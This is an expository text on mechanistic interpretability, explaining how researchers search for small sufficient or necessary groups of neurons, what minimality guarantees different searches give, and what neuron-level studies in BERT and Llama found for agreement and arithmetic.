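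Wang takes a middle course, keeping the weights frozen while the loop removes neurons and retraining the network once at the end. The choice of neurons therefore reflects the original network, but the accuracy of the final compact model does not, because the remaining neurons have had a chance to adapt. Wang tested the scores separately by removing small groups of units from LeNet-5, a small image classifier, without any retraining. Removing groups with high scores lowered accuracy by 0.72 percentage points more than removing groups with low scores. The difference is small but highly significant, and unlike the results after retraining, it is evidence about the network as it was trained.

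## Is the group that remains the smallest, or the only one?

When the pruning loop stops, a smaller group of neurons might still pass the same test, and so might a different group of the same size. Passing the test is therefore not enough to support a claim such as "these seven neurons carry the plural."

### Four kinds of minimal group

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four senses in which a group can be minimal. They illustrate them with a network of six nodes and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which is 0 or 1. The network combines its nodes with XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The nodes are

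$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

Anything XORed with itself is 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is $x_2$. An ablated node contributes 0. A group passes the test if its output equals $x_2$ for all four input combinations.

The group $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ passes because $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel. Removing both leaves $v_1$, which is enough on its own. But removing only one of them changes the output to $x_2\oplus x_1$, which is wrong whenever $x_1$ is 1, and removing only $v_1$ makes the output always 0. A researcher who tested removals one at a time would therefore conclude that the group needs all three nodes.

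Of the 64 possible groups, 16 pass. The table shows how many of them meet each definition.

| Notion | What it requires of a passing group | Groups that qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one neuron whose removal makes it fail | 16 | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single neuron makes it fail | 8 | $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any neuron or set of neurons makes it fail | 5 | $\{v_2,v_4\}$ |
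| Cardinally minimal | No passing group in the network has fewer neurons | 1 | $\{v_1\}$ |

The pair $\{v_2,v_4\}$ passes because $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$. Neither node passes alone, so the pair is subset-minimal, even though a single node elsewhere in the network also passes. Hadad and colleagues give the first five nodes as an example of a group that is only quasi-minimal. This seems to be a mistake, because removing any one of the five changes the output, so the group is also locally minimal.

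The example also shows that single ablations can be misleading. In the full network, ablating any one of the first five nodes breaks the output, so all five look necessary. But no node belongs to every passing group, because $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2,v_4\}$ both pass and share no nodes.

### What each search guarantees

The simplest search goes through the $n$ neurons once in a fixed order. It removes each neuron in turn, tests the rest, and puts the neuron back if the test fails. This greedy search takes $n$ tests.

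A single pass can keep neurons that later removals make unnecessary. In the toy network from the earlier sections, neurons A and B each add 1 to the logit of "are", a third neuron, D, subtracts 1, and "is" starts 0.5 ahead. Suppose a group passes if the model prefers "are". With all three neurons, the logit difference is 0.5. Removing A lowers it to −0.5, so A stays, and B stays for the same reason. Removing D raises it to 1.5, so the search discards D and ends with A and B. Either one would now be enough on its own. The final group therefore has no indispensable neuron, so it is not even quasi-minimal. Hadad and colleagues prove only that a single greedy pass goes through a quasi-minimal group at some point, and in this example that was the starting group of all three neurons.

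The exhaustive version repeats the pass until a pass removes no neurons. In the toy network, a second pass removes A and keeps B. The result is always locally minimal, but if each pass removes only one neuron, the search may need $n+(n-1)+\dots+1$ tests, or about $n^2/2$.

Binary search needs far fewer tests. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) introduced a version that lists the neurons in a fixed order and looks for a breaking point, a place on the list where the network passes without any of the earlier neurons but fails if the next one is removed too. With eight neurons, it first removes neurons 1 to 4. If the network passes, it tries removing 1 to 6, and otherwise only 1 and 2, and it finishes after three tests. The search returns neuron 8 alone if only that neuron matters, because the network passes after every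 removal, but it returns all eight if only neuron 1 matters, because every removal makes the network fail.

| Search | Tests for $n$ neurons | Tests for Llama's 458,752 | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about $\log_2 n$ | 19 | quasi-minimal |
| Greedy, one pass | $n$ | 458,752 | a passing group |
| Greedy, repeated passes | up to about $n^2/2$ | about 105 billion | locally minimal |

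The loop from the previous section should usually end with a much smaller group than binary search, because it orders the neurons by score and scores them again after each cut. But its guarantee is the same, and it only establishes that the lowest-scoring survivor is a breaking point. With seven survivors, stronger checks take little work. Seven tests are enough to check whether the group is locally minimal, and testing all 126 smaller groups within it shows whether it is subset-minimal.

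In the XOR network, the greedy search does not find the smallest group, whatever the order of removal. Removing any one of the first five nodes on its own breaks the output, so both greedy versions discard $v_6$ and stop with five nodes, although one would be enough.

### When adding a neuron can make a group fail

The greedy search fails on the XOR network because $\{v_1\}$ passes the test but $\{v_1,v_2\}$ does not. A test is monotonic if adding neurons to a passing group never makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always ends with a subset-minimal group.

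Suppose the search ends with a group $C$, and some smaller group $C'$ inside it also passes. Pick a neuron that is in $C$ but not in $C'$. The search kept this neuron because, when the search tried removing it, the remaining neurons failed the test. But those neurons included all of $C'$, which passes, and under a monotonic test any group that contains a passing group also passes. So $C'$ cannot exist.

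Networks violate monotonicity when some neurons work against others. The toy network is one case, since B passes alone and fails when D joins it. Hadad and colleagues give another, with three hidden units and an input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+x,$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first two units cancel, so the output is $x$. With an input of 1, removing the first unit gives an output of 0, removing the second gives 2, and removing the third gives 0. If the test demands an exact match, the greedy search keeps all three units, although the third is enough. The same construction works with any number of cancelling pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the search would keep 2,001 units where one suffices, so a locally minimal group can be larger than necessary by any factor.

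Language models probably contain milder versions of this. The "anti-agreement" neurons in pythia-1b push against the correct verb, so a group may pass without them and fail with them. If the researcher measures closeness to the full model, a group may instead fail without an anti-agreement neuron because that neuron offsets a pro-agreement one. The search can then remove the two only together. A loop that tests batches may remove such a pair, but only if both neurons land in the same batch.

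### Testing a whole range of replacement values

A researcher can also design the test to be monotonic. Hadad and colleagues do this with a demanding version of the sufficiency test, in which the ablated neurons do not get one replacement value each. The group has to keep the output close to the full model's for every set of values that the ablated neurons could take on any input in a chosen region. Written out, the requirement is

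$$\|f_C(x\mid \bar C=\alpha)-f(x)\|\le\delta \quad\text{for every } \alpha \text{ that } \bar C \text{ can take on inputs in the region},$$

where $\bar C$ is everything outside the group and $\delta$ is the tolerance. For the "plural" neuron in the previous section, which is 2 on plural subjects and 0 on singular ones, the researcher would no longer have to choose between zero, the mean and a resampled value. All of them would have to work.

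If the group must also stay close to the model on a continuous range of inputs, and the region that supplies the replacement values includes that range, the test becomes monotonic, so adding neurons to a passing group cannot make it fail. A neuron outside the group may take any value in its range. Adding it to the group fixes it at its real value, which is one of the values it could take when the smaller group passed. The larger group is therefore tested on a subset of the cases that the smaller group passed.

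This argument rests on two assumptions that real networks may not satisfy. The first is that any values one set of neurons can take can occur together with any values the other set can take, which is false for two neurons that always fire together. The second is that the neurons in the group keep their full-model activations. A keep-only test recomputes those activations from the ablated layers below, so the argument also needs the recomputed values to stay within the range.

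No one can run infinitely many tests, so Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They pair the full network with a copy containing only the candidate group, and the verifier checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than the tolerance anywhere in that region. The greedy search removes a unit only if the verifier confirms that the remaining group stays within the tolerance.

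They compared this with ordinary zero and mean ablation on four small vision models. In three of them, the units were convolutional filters (pattern detectors that a network slides across an image) instead of single neurons. In the table, "holds" is the share of groups that stay within tolerance over the whole range of replacement values. All verified groups stay within it because the search requires them to.

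| Task | Units | Zero ablation: size (holds) | Mean ablation: size (holds) | Verified size | Time per verified group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 (57.1%) | 5.4 (63.3%) | 5.4 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 20.0 (58.0%) | 19.2 (55.7%) | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 32.6 (38.0%) | 33.4 (40.5%) | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
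| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 65.1 (46.4%) | 64.1 (33.3%) | 65.6 | 90 minutes |

Roughly half of the groups that pass with one replacement value fail with some other value in the range. This supports the advice to repeat the final test with a second kind of ablation, and suggests that even two kinds may not be enough. The verified groups are about the same size as the others, so the stronger guarantee takes more time but hardly any extra units. However, none of the methods narrowed the largest model much, and the verified groups for everyday objects kept 91% of the filters.

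In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues kept zero ablation and varied the input images. When the search tested only three images at a time, slight changes to those images often pushed the group's output outside the tolerance. For handwritten digits, only 19.2% of the groups stayed within it for every small change. Verified groups had to be somewhat larger here, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6.

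None of this yet applies to language models. The largest of these networks has 72 units, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers. A researcher studying how Llama represents the plural can only sample replacement values.

### Finding the smallest group by looking for what breaks the network

Even with a monotonic test, the greedy search can miss the smallest group. Suppose that neuron P adds 3 to the logit of "are", neurons Q, R and S add 1 each, and "is" starts 2.5 ahead. Every neuron raises the logit of the correct verb, so adding one never makes a passing group fail. P alone is enough, and so are Q, R and S together. If the search tests P first, it discards P and ends with the other three. That group is subset-minimal, but it is three times the size of the smallest group.

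Blocking sets offer a way to find P without testing every possible group. A set of neurons is a blocking set if removing it from the full network makes the test fail. The smallest blocking sets here are {P, Q}, {P, R} and {P, S}, since removing any of these pairs leaves two neurons that add only 1 each. If the test is monotonic, every passing group must contain at least one neuron from each blocking set. A group that contained none of a blocking set's neurons would lie within the neurons left after removing that set, and since those fail the test, the group would fail too.

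The converse also holds. A group that includes at least one member of every blocking set must pass. If it failed, everything outside the group would be a blocking set with no member in the group. The smallest passing group is therefore the smallest group that includes at least one member of every blocking set, which mathematicians call a minimum hitting set. In the example it is {P}.

Hadad and colleagues use this to search for the smallest group. They look for blocking sets of one neuron, then two, then three. After each step, they compute the minimum hitting set of the blocking sets found so far and test it. If it passes, it is the smallest group in the network. If it fails, its size is a lower bound on the size of the smallest group. In the example, removing a single neuron never breaks the network, but removing a pair does in three of the six cases. The minimum hitting set of those three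 pairs is P, which passes.

The lower bound is useful even when the search does not finish, because it shows how much smaller the greedy group could be. On the digit network, some greedy groups were exactly as small as the bound, which proves that no smaller group passes the same test. But the number of sets to test rises steeply with the number of neurons, from 4,991 sets of up to three with 31 neurons to about 16 quadrillion triples alone with Llama's 458,752.

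The relation also holds in reverse, so the smallest blocking set is the minimum hitting set of all passing groups. Necessity and sufficiency tests therefore examine the same structure, but the groups they identify can differ greatly in size.

### How hard is it to find the smallest group?

Adolfi and colleagues prove that, in multilayer perceptrons, it is NP-hard to find a group of neurons of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output, even for a single input and with simple zero ablation. Multilayer perceptrons are the kind of network that makes up the MLP layers of a transformer. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which no one has found an efficient method. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

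Adolfi and colleagues show that many versions of the problem stay hard even in networks with few layers. Many also stay hard under several kinds of approximation, such as accepting a group within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest or using a randomised method that is right most of the time. Some versions, such as those that require the group to match the model on every possible input, may be harder still. A quasi-minimal group, by contrast, is easy to find with the binary search.

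Sharma and Srivastava (2020) prove a stronger result about models of biological circuits in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and most computer scientists believe it contains much harder problems than NP. Each neuron in the model is on when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and off otherwise. Finding the smallest set of neurons that preserves a behaviour is PSPACE-hard, and so is finding the individual neurons whose silencing abolishes it. Both problems remain PSPACE-hard even when each neuron has at most six connections and the weights come from a small fixed set.

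The result depends on loops in the circuit. A neuron's activity can return to it later, so the circuit may pass through an enormous number of states before its output neuron fires. Sharma and Srivastava show that predicting whether the output neuron will ever fire is PSPACE-hard, which makes finding the smallest set hard too. A transformer computes its next-token prediction in a single forward pass with no such loops, so researchers can find out what an ablated model does by running it. The proof therefore does not carry over to narrowing in language models. Adolfi and colleagues similarly say that other hardness results for abstract biological networks cannot inform the search for circuits in artificial ones.

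Adolfi and colleagues' own NP-hardness result is more relevant, but it concerns the worst case. It implies that no efficient method can find the smallest group in every network, unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently. The neurons for the plural in Llama may still be easy to find, because training may have produced a structure that simplifies the search. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis. They argue that researchers know too little about these problems to justify more favourable assumptions, and that experiments in which existing methods found unfaithful circuits suggest real cases are at least as hard. That evidence is indirect, because a rough method can fail on an easy problem.

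In practice, the search can be easier than the theory suggests. The hitting-set problem is NP-hard, but modern solvers often handle it quickly. The hardness also applies only to finding the smallest group, and greedy search finds a subset-minimal group in $n$ tests when the test is monotonic. Finally, once few candidates remain, researchers can test every combination, as a later section shows for six neurons. This identifies the smallest group among those candidates, but a smaller group could still exist that includes neurons the loop discarded earlier.

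### Equally small groups

Even proving that a group is the smallest would not show that it is the only one of its size. Suppose the model gets the verb right as long as at least one neuron from each of ten pairs is active. The smallest passing groups then have ten neurons, one from each pair. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ such groups, and all of them are minimal in all four senses.

The order of removal determines which group the researcher reports. A greedy search discards whichever member of a pair it tests first and then must keep the other. Two runs in random order would agree on five of the ten neurons on average and would return the same group only once in 1,024 tries. Ordering the neurons by attribution score is no less arbitrary, because interchangeable neurons have nearly equal scores and the choice of example sentences may determine which one scores lower.

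The core group in this example also fails the necessity test. Ablating all ten of its neurons leaves the behaviour intact because their ten partners are still active. (Behaviour can also survive an ablation through self-repair, which a later section covers.) But ablating both members of a single pair destroys the behaviour. A search for the smallest sufficient group would therefore find ten neurons, and a search for the smallest necessary group would find two, although twenty neurons in the model can help produce the behaviour.

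Repeating the search in different orders would reveal the problem, because each of the twenty neurons would survive about half the runs, while a neuron that no other can replace would survive all of them. If the test is monotonic, it is quicker to remove each neuron on its own from the full network, since a neuron belongs to every passing group exactly when the full network fails without it. Adolfi and colleagues call the neurons shared by all minimal sufficient circuits the "necessary circuit", which is empty for the ten pairs.

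Neuroscientists face the same question when they simulate nervous systems. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) searched for small sufficient groups in simulations built from fruit fly connectomes, which are maps of neurons and their connections. One simulation has 4,604 neurons and produces the rhythm of walking. Other researchers had already reduced it to 148: one neuron that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons, and three interneurons. Mahdavi and colleagues always kept the stimulus neuron and the motor neurons, and searched the rest of the simulation seven times, each with a different random seed. They tried removing large blocks of neurons at once and split any block that they could not remove.

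Three of the seven runs found exactly the three published interneurons. Two others also ended with 148 neurons but kept a different interneuron in place of one of the three. The last two stopped at 319 and 4,046 neurons, even though all the runs had the same budget and none used it up. A researcher who ran the search only once could have reported any of these results.

Whether both groups of 148 count as sufficient depends on how large a drop in the score for rhythmic activity is tolerated. On 32 new settings of the simulation's random parameters, the published group lowered the score by 0.017 on average, and the alternative lowered it by 0.078. With a tolerance of 0.05, only the published group passes, but both pass with a tolerance of 0.10. Mahdavi and colleagues state that sufficient circuits are "generally non-unique". Among the groups they found in this simulation, that is true only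 at the looser tolerance. So in language models, lowering the 0.9 threshold in the pruning loop can both shrink the core group and let other groups pass that a stricter test would have excluded.

The group that remains also depends on the task. When Mahdavi and colleagues changed the requirement from a strong average rhythm to a rhythm in at least half of the usual motor neurons, the search kept mostly different interneurons. The two groups had 11 interneurons between them and shared only three.

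Another of their simulations, of 2,488 neurons in the fly's nerve cord, shows how a small group can pass the test because of neurons that the search never removes. The search always keeps 72 neurons, which either receive the stimulus or drive the muscles, and can remove the other 2,416. When Mahdavi and colleagues removed all 2,416, the remaining 72 still produced a response that scored 0.369 for similarity to the intact one, where 1 is a perfect match. In this simulation, the groups chosen by the search also preserved the response no better than random groups of the same size.

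That version treated every neuron as excitatory, able only to make others more active. With inhibitory neurons included and the connections rescaled, the 72 protected neurons scored 0.949 by themselves, so almost any group would pass, including an empty one. But in a simulation of the fly's whole central nervous system, the protected neurons scored 0.254 and failed every run. Adding 93 neurons chosen by the search reduced the loss from 0.746 to 0.462, which passed only because the tolerance was a generous 0.5.

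When a researcher ablates MLP neurons in a language model, the attention heads stay active. If they already make the right verb more likely, a very small group of neurons can pass a test of raw accuracy without contributing much. The faithfulness score from the previous section corrects for this, because a group that adds nothing scores 0.

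## How small are the groups found in language models?

Researchers have reported groups ranging from six neurons to more than 2,000. These sizes are hard to compare because they searched different parts of the model, counted different units, and applied different tests to what remained after pruning.

### Neurons that a classifier needs

Early studies looked for small groups of neurons that a probe could read. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied four models, including BERT, which fills in hidden words. Their probe was a linear classifier trained to predict a label for each word, such as its part of speech, from the model's activations. They call each coordinate of a layer's output a "neuron", so BERT has 13 layers of 768 neurons, or 9,984 in total.

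They ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier. They then trained a new classifier on only the top-ranked neurons, adding 1% of the neurons at a time until its accuracy came within 0.5 percentage points of the accuracy with all the neurons. This procedure builds a group up instead of pruning one down. The table gives the results for BERT from this search and from a second one with a looser tolerance.

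| What the classifier predicts | All 9,984 neurons | Within 0.5 points | Within about 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0% | 400 neurons (95.9%) | 250 neurons (93.7%) |
| Category of meaning | 92.1% | 400 neurons (92.1%) | 250 neurons (91.4%) |
| Phrase boundaries | 95.0% | 1,000 neurons (95.0%) | 600 neurons (93.5%) |
| Syntactic role | 92.2% | 1,500 neurons (92.4%) | 698 neurons (91.7%) |

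The size of the group depends heavily on how much accuracy loss the researcher accepts. For syntactic role, giving up less than one point of accuracy cuts the group by more than half. The ranking of neurons matters less for syntactic role than for parts of speech. When the classifier could use only 20% of BERT's neurons, without retraining, the top-ranked 20% gave 75% accuracy on syntactic role and a random 20% gave 71%. For parts of speech, the figures were 90% and 28%.

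A probe can score well by memorising which label goes with which word. To check for this, Durrani and colleagues gave each word a random label and measured how well a probe could learn those labels. The gap between the probe's scores on the real and random tasks grew from 14 points with all of BERT's neurons to 32 points with the best 400, so the probe could memorise less with the smaller group.

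However, all of the ablation took place inside the classifier, while the language model ran normally. Like other probing results, this one therefore doesn't show whether BERT uses these 400 neurons when it predicts a word.

Yonatan Belinkov, who worked on that study, later co-wrote a critique of the approach, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021). The paper compared three rankings of the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT. The first used classifier weights, much as Durrani and colleagues had done. The second added neurons one by one according to how much they helped a classifier that assumes activations follow a bell curve. The third ranked neurons without a classifier, by how much their average activation differs between, say, singular and plural words.

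Their first objection is that accuracy depends on the quality of the classifier as well as the quality of the ranking. They tested the classifiers with different rankings in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of these, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. High accuracy from a small group is therefore weak evidence that the search picked the right neurons.

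Their second objection is that the model may not use the information the classifier detects. They could usually set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without increasing the model's errors. They had more success shifting activations from the average for one grammatical value towards the average for another. Shifting the 50 neurons in layer 2 that differ most between masculine and feminine words in Spanish made the model predict the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time, while setting the same neurons to zero never did.

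The ranking that was best at finding small groups for classifiers did worst in most of these interventions. In layer 12, shifting 140 neurons chosen by this ranking changed the grammatical number of a Spanish word in 16% of cases, while shifting 80 neurons chosen by average activation changed it in 40%. This supports the objection, but the shift was very large, up to eight times the difference between the averages for the highest-ranked neuron. The results show that later layers respond to these neurons when they are shifted this far, but don't establish that the model normally depends on them.

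### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested the language model itself, Llama 3.1 8B, on four sentence templates. The simplest is "The parents". The others put more words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or use relative clauses, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Each template has 300 matched pairs of singular and plural sentences for the search and another 40 for the test.

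The procedure scores every neuron on the 300 pairs, keeps those with the highest scores, and replaces the rest with their mean activations, all in a single pass. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness averaged close to 1 and completeness close to 0 across the four templates, both nearly perfect scores.

A group chosen this way may not be minimal, since no later round checks whether some of the 200 became unnecessary once the others were included. Requiring good completeness also makes the group larger, because it must include spare copies, such as neuron B in the earlier example.

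The figure of 200 also includes a neuron once for each token at which it was selected. "The secretaries near the cars" has five words, so the search had about 2.3 million candidates. In a larger group of 500 that Arora and colleagues examined for this template, the same layer-19 neuron appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars", so the number of distinct neurons is smaller than the reported size. The ablation covered only MLP neurons, so attention could still carry information from the subject to the verb.

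#### Why the place of measurement matters

Groups of MLP output coordinates have to be about 100 times larger than groups of hidden units. The down-projection between the two adds up the neurons' scaled output vectors. In Llama, it turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 output coordinates, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer.

Suppose that only one neuron matters, and that all 4,096 entries of its output vector contribute equally to the choice of verb. A researcher can preserve its whole effect by keeping one unit before the down-projection, but needs 3,687 coordinates to preserve 90% of the effect afterward. Real output vectors are less even and different neurons share coordinates, so the gap is smaller in practice. Arora and colleagues found that a few hidden units have much higher scores than the rest, so a short list can capture most of the effect. They saw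 a similar hundredfold gap in Google's Gemma-2-2B, and the same general pattern in the larger Gemma-2-9B. They also argue that hidden units can compete with features learned by a separate network. A later section covers that dispute.

#### How RelP scores neurons

Arora and colleagues got down to about 200 neurons partly by using a better attribution score, relevance patching (RelP). RelP differs from a gradient score in how it passes credit backwards through the nonlinear parts of the network. With integrated gradients, they needed larger groups to reach the same faithfulness.

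One such part is the activation function inside Llama's neurons. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, called the gate and up weights, and its activation is

$$m_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot u_i),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z\,\sigma(z),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At $z=-1.28$, the SiLU curve is at its lowest point, with a value of about −0.28. The gradient there is zero, so an ordinary score would give no credit to an earlier neuron that pushed $z$ to this value. Yet moving $z$ to zero would change the result by 0.28. RelP holds $\sigma(z)$ fixed at 0.218 and treats the function as multiplication by that constant. The score becomes −1.28 × 0.218 = −0.28, which is exactly right.

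RelP also keeps the attention weights fixed, along with the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream. It uses a separate rule for multiplying gate and up. If the two factors are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for both, a total of 12. RelP halves each score so that the total is 6. Without this rule, the credit would double each time it passed through an MLP layer.

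Because RelP freezes the attention weights, its scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing which words an attention head attends to. These approximations affect only the ranking, though, since the final test runs the original model.

*RelP* compared the scores with the measured effects of replacing activations, using 100 prompts like "Mary gave the apple to". For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 with RelP and 0.006 with ordinary gradients. Those scores were for whole layer outputs, not single neurons, and the advantage is not always so large. When Arora and colleagues tried RelP on large components of Llama 3.1 in the MIB benchmark, its average error was 0.08, the same as a simple gradient method's, compared with 0.74 for a random choice. RelP's advantage is clearer in the neuron-level experiments, and it needs one backward run, compared with ten for the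 integrated gradients they used.

#### Steering an answer about state capitals

Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six clusters, with names such as "Texas" (two neurons) and "say a capital" (four).

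They then multiplied the activations in each cluster by numbers between −4 and 4. For five of the six clusters, at least one multiplier changed the model's answer. Suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons carry the intermediate step. Scaling the "state" cluster did not change the answer, although the cluster's descriptions were plausible.

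One neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" cluster, had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. The researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases by scaling the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value. This is good evidence that the neuron influences whether the model names a capital. The rest of the network, including the other neurons on the list, was active throughout, so the experiment does not test whether this neuron is sufficient on its own.

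### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a smaller group with a different kind of search. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums of numbers up to 100. They first looked for the part of the residual stream that holds the answer, rather than starting with neurons.

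They did this with distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions in the stream while the model's weights stay frozen. Take the prompts "six months after August" (February) and "one month after March" (April). The researcher runs both and copies the first prompt's values into the second, but only along the chosen directions. If $h_c$ is the stream for the first prompt, $h_o$ the stream for the second, and the columns of $R$ the directions, the new stream is

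$$h=h_o+R\,(R^\top h_c-R^\top h_o).$$

If the directions hold the answer, the model should now complete the second prompt with "February". Training adjusts the directions until swaps like this work as often as possible.

Feucht and colleagues repeated the search at every layer for the answer and the two inputs. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either input of a calendar or clock question with more than 95% success. Just after it, success at swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked almost every time. This suggested that the MLP in layer 18 combines the two inputs.

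The last step was to find the neurons in that layer that write to the answer directions. For a neuron with output vector $v_i$, the score is

$$\omega_i=\frac{\|R^\top v_i\|}{\|v_i\|},$$

which is 1 if the vector lies entirely within those directions and 0 if it lies entirely outside them. For plain addition, the search used 16 directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers, so a random vector would score about 0.06. Feucht and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, and 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons passed. They used ablation only to test the result. The table gives the model's accuracy for offsets of up to one full cycle, such as 12 months, and for plain addition.

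| Task | Full model | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The group is nearly sufficient for weekdays and months, but less so for hours and addition. Most of the extra errors in addition occur with large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded a few useful neurons. Accuracy without the group is well above chance on every task, so other parts of the model can supply some of the answer.

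The 28 neurons for addition perform one step of the computation, whereas the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement come from layers throughout the model. We therefore can't conclude from these counts that addition takes fewer neurons. The keep-only test for addition ablated neurons in a single layer and left the other 31 layers intact. Earlier layers bring the two numbers to the last token, and later layers turn the sum into a month.

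#### What the 28 neurons compute

Each of the 28 neurons responds to the sum in a repeating pattern, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. The neurons with period 5 together indicate that the sum has a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so it could be 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on. Those with period 2 indicate that it is even, which narrows the candidates to 2, 12, 22 and so on. The neurons with longer periods then separate 22 from the other candidates.

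Within a period, the answer depends on several neurons together. Their output vectors, each scaled by its activation, add up to a vector that points to the right remainder on a circle. For the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between their gate weights and their up weights. For example, one neuron's gate weights respond to starting hours that are multiples of five, and its up weights respond to offsets that are one more than a multiple of five, such as 6 or 11. The two responses are multiplied, so the activation is large only for certain combinations of hour and offset.

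Earlier researchers disagreed about whether language models add in this way. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), some found periodic components in how models represent numbers, while others attributed arithmetic to a collection of heuristics in specific neurons. The 28 neurons fit parts of both accounts, since each neuron has a recognisable role and the repeating patterns combine into a general procedure.

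### A concept, a task or a sentence template?

A small group of neurons that passes on held-out examples may represent something narrower than its label suggests. Suppose a search on sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" finds a group labeled "plural". If the neurons represent the plural in general, they should also affect whether the model predicts "itself" or "themselves". If they handle only subject-verb agreement, they should affect verbs in any kind of sentence but perhaps not pronouns. They might also work only in sentences with this exact structure. The group would pass on held-out sentences from the same template in all three cases, so that test can't distinguish them.

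To tell them apart, a researcher can freeze the group and repeat the ablations on different tasks and on inputs unlike those used in the search. Arora and colleagues searched and tested within each template, so their main result does not settle the question. They also count neurons by token position, which makes a group hard to test on other inputs, since the fifth token of one template has no counterpart in "The parents". A researcher would have to drop the token positions and keep only the neurons.

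The text that makes individual neurons fire gives some hints about whether a group represents the concept or the task. A layer-17 neuron from the group of 500 fires on plural nouns in several languages, so it seems to represent the concept. At the last word before the verb, most of the neurons come from very late layers and encode whether the verb is singular or plural, so they seem closer to the task. A single group may therefore contain both. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov compared the 100 neurons whose activations differ most between singular and plural in each language. Spanish and French share 70 of them, when chance would give 13. Both findings concern when neurons are active, and neither shows that ablating the neurons would have the same effect elsewhere.

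Feucht and colleagues did run the test, choosing the 28 neurons using plain addition alone and then ablating them on months, weekdays and hours (results in the table above). They also reworded the calendar and clock questions and kept the same neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, described in the first section, also covers several forms of the same problem, but it looks for neurons that matter in all of them, so the selection itself ensures some reuse.

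| Wording | Full model | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays: what day will it be? | 95% | 98% | 50% |
| Weekdays: a deadline | 41% | 41% | 22% |
| Months: a birthday | 51% | 52% | 34% |
| Months: a birth | 19% | 27% | 13% |
| Hours: a flight | 39% | 20% | 23% |
| Hours: military time | 86% | 79% | 48% |

Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy in all six cases, so the group is not tied to one template. Keeping only these neurons active in the layer preserved accuracy less reliably across templates. On the question about a flight, it cut accuracy by almost half, to slightly below the accuracy with the 28 removed. The results for the wording about a birth are not very informative, because the full model gets only 19% of those questions right.

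Reuse by itself can also be misleading. While tracing circuits for state capitals and other tasks, Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons that turned up for every dataset and at many token positions. The researchers excluded these neurons by hand because neurons that are always active are little help in understanding a particular task. Those 12 would pass a test of reuse more easily than any neuron for the plural. A group's activations should therefore also change when the concept changes and other things stay the same.

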